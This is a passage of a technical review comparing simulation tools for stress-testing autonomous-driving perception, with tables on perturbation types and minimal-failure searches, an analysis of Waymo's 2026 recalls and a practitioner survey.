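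Bisection is just as vulnerable to a spurious crash. In the earlier example, the car crashed if the detector missed the pedestrian for more than about 0.67 seconds. If the second run, at 0.4 seconds, had ended in a spurious crash, the search would never have gone back above 0.4 seconds. The next three runs would all have passed, and the search would have placed the boundary between 0.35 and 0.4 seconds, which looks precise but is too low by almost half.

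A larger search is more likely to report a spurious failure because it tests more perturbations and keeps the smallest failure it finds. If 1,000 harmless perturbations each have a 1% chance of a spurious failure, about ten will appear to fail. If any of these is smaller than the smallest perturbation that causes a real failure, the search will report it instead.

Repeating each run and requiring three failures in a row would reduce a 5% spurious failure rate to about 0.01%, provided the runs are independent. But if a genuine failure occurs in only half of runs, the same rule would reject it seven times out of eight. A better definition of the minimal perturbation is the smallest one that causes a hazard with at least a stated probability, such as 50%. Measuring that probability to within about 20 percentage points takes about 20 runs, which turns an hour of simulation into most of a day.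 Engineers can save time by repeating only the runs near the apparent boundary.

Another remedy is to trust only failures that occur in several simulators, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes. This would exclude many failures caused by one simulator's bugs, but it could also discard failures that would occur on real roads. Snow made DAVE-2 fail often in Udacity and rarely in Donkey Car, and comparing the two simulators cannot show which result is closer to real driving.

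If the variation comes from random choices in the driving software, the real car will vary too, and the probability of failure is a property of the car. Variation from the simulator's rendering or timing is an artifact of the test, and engineers should remove it before they report a threshold.

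## The tools compared by input type and by search for minimal perturbations

Even a reproducible failure threshold applies only to the kind of change the tool can make. DeepJanus, for example, searches over the shape of the road, so its results don't show how the car would drive with a dirty lens. The table below compares 15 tools by the inputs they cover, the failures they count and the quantity their searches minimise.

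### How the ratings work

The five types of out-of-distribution (OOD) input come from Ferreira and colleagues. The ratings are an analysis of the tools' published descriptions, not the developers' own claims, and they follow this rule:

- "Yes" means that the tool already produces inputs of this type.
- "Possible" means that engineers could add such inputs and keep the tool's search method and its definition of failure.
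- "No" means that they would have to replace part of the method.

Some possible inputs take much more work to add than others. Lambertenghi and colleagues gave PerturbationDrive an interface for new image effects, so adding another kind of noise takes a short piece of code. Adding an unfamiliar animal to a simulator, however, requires a 3D model that moves plausibly.

The ratings assume a perception model trained on ordinary street scenes in clear daylight. The adversarial column counts only patterns or image changes that someone optimises against the perception model, because a broader definition would include almost every search for failures.

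| Tool | Noise | Distributional shift | Novelty | Sensor anomaly | Adversarial input | Where the change enters | Loop | What counts as failure | What the search minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| semImFuzz | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Sensor data | Open | Pixel accuracy falls by a point or more | Nothing; edits are random |
| MultiCorrupt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Sensor data | Open | No threshold; measures lost accuracy | Nothing; levels are fixed |
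| Sim-ATAV | Possible | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible | Scene | Closed | The car violates a written requirement | Safety margin, or its distance from zero |
| VerifAI | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Scene | Closed | The car violates a written requirement | Safety margin, in its guided modes |
| SiMOOD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Sensor data | Closed | Hazard, such as a collision | Not stated |
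| PerturbationDrive | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes | Possible | Sensor data | Both | In closed loop, leaving the lane or a timeout | Intensity of one effect |
| PAST | Possible | Yes | No | Yes | No | Sensor data | Open | Large tracking or prediction error | Improbability of the disturbance |
| Piazzoni and colleagues' error models | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Perception output | Closed | The car comes within 1 m of another road user | Nothing; errors are random |
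| DeepJanus | Possible | Possible | No | Possible | No | Scene | Closed | The car leaves its lane | A pair of roads' distance from the failure boundary |
| Sadeghi and colleagues' planner search | No | No | No | No | No | Perception output | Closed | The car breaks a driving rule | Size of the perception errors |
| CARLA-GeAR | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Yes | Scene | Open | No threshold; measures lost accuracy | The model's accuracy |
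| Wang and colleagues' six-camera search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Sensor data | Open | No threshold; measures lost accuracy | Detection accuracy, within set limits |
| Fail2Drive | Possible | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Scene | Closed | Collision, traffic violation or unfinished route | Nothing; scenes are hand-written |
| Baresi and colleagues' repainting | Possible | Yes | Possible | Possible | No | Sensor data | Closed | The car leaves its lane or hits something | Nothing; conditions are fixed |
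| DESIGNATE | Possible | Possible | No | Possible | No | Scene | Open | Poor labelling of cars | Labelling accuracy and similarity to earlier finds |

PerturbationDrive is rated "possible" for novelty because its bird clips are only overlays on the image. DESIGNATE redraws every scene from a map of known classes, which would erase an adversarial patch or an unfamiliar object. The two tools that change the perception output never give the model an image. Engineers could fit Piazzoni and colleagues' error models to recordings of any condition, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues' search generates errors directly, without linking them to any input.

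Eight tools cover distributional shift, but only SiMOOD and Fail2Drive cover novelty, probably because shift is easier to simulate, since one fog filter works on every image. Only PerturbationDrive, PAST and the planner search look for the smallest change that causes a failure. DeepJanus maps the failure boundary but doesn't look for the smallest change that reaches it.

### Unusual arrangements of familiar objects

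Six tools have no "yes" under any of the five input types. Two of these change only the perception output. The other four, semImFuzz, VerifAI, DeepJanus and DESIGNATE, mainly rearrange familiar things, such as traffic cones and an orange car.

Such a scene can be OOD by the statistical definition even though every object in it belongs to a known class, the weather is ordinary, the sensor works, and there is no attack. For example, a training set may contain thousands of cones and hundreds of orange cars but no image with both.

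It would be more useful to treat arrangements of familiar objects as a sixth input type than to count them as distributional shift, because the two problems need different tools. A filter can add fog to a finished image, but turning a parked car sideways requires control of the scene. Sim-ATAV and Fail2Drive would also fit the sixth type, making six tools in all.

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific attention from the car's designers. This includes ordinary data in a rare combination, such as high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn. An unusual object far from the road is an anomaly but not an edge case, because it doesn't make driving harder.

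This definition suits safety testing better than one based on how strange an image looks, but it has no fixed threshold for "rare". Rahmani and colleagues note that the threshold depends on the system, the conditions it is designed for and the organisation's safety goals. Two companies could therefore classify the same scene differently.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

The tools also differ in what they mean by a small change:

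- **Lowest intensity:** PerturbationDrive raises one image effect until the car fails.
- **Least distance:** Sadeghi and colleagues look for the list of objects closest to the truth that still makes the planner fail.
- **Highest probability:** PAST looks for the likeliest disturbance that causes a failure.
- **Single semantic change:** Fail2Drive changes one meaningful thing about a route, for example by removing a warning sign.

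The braking example shows how these meanings can give different answers. The car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses them for seven frames. Suppose fog at level 3 causes seven missed frames, and so does fog at level 1 combined with noise at level 1. Level 3 fog occurs on 1% of drives, level 1 fog on 10% and level 1 noise on 2%. If level 1 fog and level 1 noise are independent, they occur together on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of drives. The combination therefore uses lower levels than the dense fog but occurs less often.

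| Measure | Fog at level 3 | Fog and noise at level 1 | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the levels | 3 | 2 | Fog and noise |
| Distance, in missed frames | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.002 | Fog alone |
| Number of semantic changes | 1 | 2 | Fog alone |

The combination has a smaller summed level, but the dense fog is five times as likely, so engineers who want to prevent the most crashes should start with the fog. A planner that receives only the list of objects cannot distinguish the two cases.

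The ranking by summed level depends on how the developers divided their scales. If the noise filter had twice as many levels, the same noise would be at level 2, and the two perturbations would tie at 3. The ranking by probability depends on the assumption that fog and noise occur independently. Fog often forms around dawn, when dim light also makes camera images noisier. If more than 10% of drives in light fog also had light noise, the combination would be more likely than dense fog.

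Engineers can put off choosing a measure by listing every failure in which lowering any one effect would make the car safe. Both perturbations in the example could be on the list, since one has less fog and the other has less noise. Engineers can then rank the list by probability to decide what to fix first, or use the fog levels to decide when the car should stop driving. The list may be long if the tool has as many effects as SiMOOD.

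Rahmani and colleagues cite a distinction between edge cases, which have one parameter at an extreme, and corner cases, which combine several parameters that are each normal. Dense fog is an edge case, and light fog with light noise is a corner case. A search that raises one effect at a time can find only edge cases.

### Where the tools leave gaps

The table suggests three gaps, but recent studies partly fill each of them. Companies may also have unpublished tools that go further.

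Three of the tools search for the smallest change that causes a failure, but none of them covers novelty. *Beyond Infraction Scores* comes close by testing with a vending machine, but it varies the machine's position rather than how unfamiliar it is. No tool in the table searches for the object that most resembles a familiar class, such as pedestrians or cars, and still causes a crash.

A search for minimal perturbations needs a measure of how unfamiliar an object is. Physical size is a poor measure because the smallest object a detector misses might be a twig, which the car can safely drive over. Two models in Fail2Drive responded better to deer than to pigs, so a tool could change an animal's height and leg length in small steps, from those of a deer to those of a pig, to find where a model stops reacting. The tool would also need a rule for which objects are dangerous to hit.

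Consistent changes to several sensors are also rare. MultiCorrupt uses the same fog settings for camera images and laser scans, but only in open-loop tests. Baresi and colleagues tested a driving model that uses both sensors, but repainted only its camera images. The July 2026 study *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* altered both kinds of data on a moving car, but each for a separate driving system. It notes that there has been little closed-loop work of this kind on real roads, particularly with several types of sensor.

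Testing sensors separately can miss a crash that occurs when they fail together. Suppose smoke makes both the camera and the LiDAR miss a pedestrian for seven frames. If engineers alter one sensor's data at a time, the other sensor still detects the pedestrian and the car brakes. Real smoke would affect both, and the car would hit the pedestrian. This problem arises more with weather, smoke and sensor faults than with new objects, because a simulator can draw the same object for both sensors.

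The third gap is in changes that develop as the car drives, though some tools already test such changes. PAST and *PerturbationDrive* vary disturbances over time, and *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes DeepManeuver, which makes its perturbations depend on the state of the simulated car.

None of the tools in the table searches over the timing of a natural process. Smoke may drift across the road just as a pedestrian steps out, or a bus may hide a traffic officer for three seconds. In such cases, the smallest dangerous change might be the shortest interruption rather than the thickest smoke. Sadeghi and colleagues search for short gaps in detection, but their method does not identify the physical events that would cause them.

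### Waymo's recalls of 2026

Waymo's recalls provide a practical check on the table. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in April 2026, detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and followed severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo restricted driving where floods were likely while it worked on a permanent remedy.

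Construction zones led to another recall in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

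All of Waymo's driverless cars had updated software by 29 June. Waymo still counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and issued a new recall, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

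On the same day, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might not stay stopped after obeying a hand signal at intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. In the collision that prompted the recall, the car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

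The next table matches these scenes to the tools based on the tools' published features. Nobody has reported running these tests.

| Scene | Nearest tools | Possible minimal change | What the tools would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flooded road | Fail2Drive's blocked roads; Foutter and colleagues' edited photographs | The least water that the car should refuse to enter but does not | Water that affects the car's grip, and a rule against entering it |
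| Cones closing a freeway lane | VerifAI, Sim-ATAV, Fail2Drive | The smallest increase in cone spacing that makes the car enter | A rule against entering closed lanes |
| An officer hidden from view | VerifAI for the scene; Sadeghi and colleagues' search for the missed detections | The shortest interruption after which the car moves off | Hand signals, and a rule against moving without permission |

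The flood is a difficult case for perception tests because the car detected the water, so a test that checked only for detection would have recorded a pass. The filing does not state whether the car judged the depth correctly, so perception may still have contributed. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop, so it has to recognise impassable water from at least that far away.

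Foutter and colleagues' method would suit a first test of the flood scenario because it checks a model's planned path as well as its explanation, but an edited photograph cannot show what happens when the car reaches the water.

VerifAI could probably have generated the cone scenes if engineers had varied the spacing of the cones and added a hazard that could cause the car to change lanes. The definition of failure matters more here than the search, because the 11 later incidents involved no collisions and a test that counted only collisions would have passed all of them. Sim-ATAV and VerifAI accept written requirements, so engineers could specify that the car must never enter a closed lane.

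In the officer scene, if engineers can represent the hand signals in the perception output, bisection could find how long the officer has to disappear from view before the car moves. Suppose the car waits after losing sight of the officer for one second but moves off after five. Five more runs would narrow that four-second range to an eighth of a second. The result would be useful only if the officer is still there and the car should keep waiting.

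These matches benefit from hindsight. A tool that can represent a scene will not necessarily find it, because engineers first have to choose what the search may vary. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a robotaxi that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car zigzags across the lanes to slow traffic. Engineers could describe those movements in VerifAI, but only if they thought to include them. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a set of rules, which helps explain why nobody can list all such scenes in advance.

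The recalls also don't fit well into the five OOD types. Closed lanes and hand signals mostly involve familiar objects whose arrangement or movement changes what the car should do. Zoox's smoke recall is closer to the inputs that SiMOOD and PerturbationDrive produce.

### What practitioners say they lack

People who test driving systems have described similar shortcomings. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, 59% of them from research institutes. Of the respondents' systems, 95% used LiDAR and 93% used cameras, so at least 88% used both. The lack of consistent multi-sensor tests is therefore a problem for most of the systems in the survey.

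Liao and colleagues then asked follow-up questions about the shortcomings of current methods. The table gives the four most general complaints.

| What respondents said was lacking | Share of follow-up responses |
|---|---|
| Diverse corner cases | 58.9% |
| A close match between simulation and real driving | 50.7% |
| Comprehensive criteria for judging tests | 30.1% |
| Defences against attacks | 26.0% |

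The percentages correspond to 43, 37, 22 and 19 out of 73 responses, but Liao and colleagues also state that 27 people took part in the follow-up and do not explain the difference. The questions also asked many people directly for disadvantages, so the answers show which problems came to mind, not how serious they were. In the main survey, 79% of ratings for current perception tests were positive.

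The respondents' examples of missing corner cases combine several kinds of input. One described a car travelling fast through heavy fog at night when a black animal crosses the road, and another wanted pedestrians who appear suddenly in a blizzard. SiMOOD and Fail2Drive both cover distributional shift and novelty, but Fail2Drive makes one deliberate change per route, and SiMOOD's published examples do not include a scene like the first. To search for the mildest dangerous version of either scene, a tool would need to control traffic, weather and timing together.

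The complaints about test criteria match the lesson from the closed-lane recalls. One practitioner pointed out that a car can keep its collision rate low by braking hard too often, which may cause rear-end collisions. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people testing autonomous vehicles, often because the car reacted to debris that was not there. Most closed-loop tools in the table would miss this problem. Fail2Drive is a partial exception, because some of its routes include changes that require no reaction.

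Academics gave 84% of the responses that raised concern about attacks. Search-based testing of individual components was also more common at research institutes than in industry. Tools that look for the worst or smallest change may therefore reflect researchers' interests more than companies' current practice.

Liao and colleagues identify seven needs, and a search for minimal perturbations is not among them. But one respondent complained that a test of the whole system shows the outcome without showing which part went wrong. A minimal perturbation could help engineers find that part. If a car passes the test with six missed frames and crashes with seven, they can compare two nearly identical runs and look for the moment when the planner's decisions diverge.
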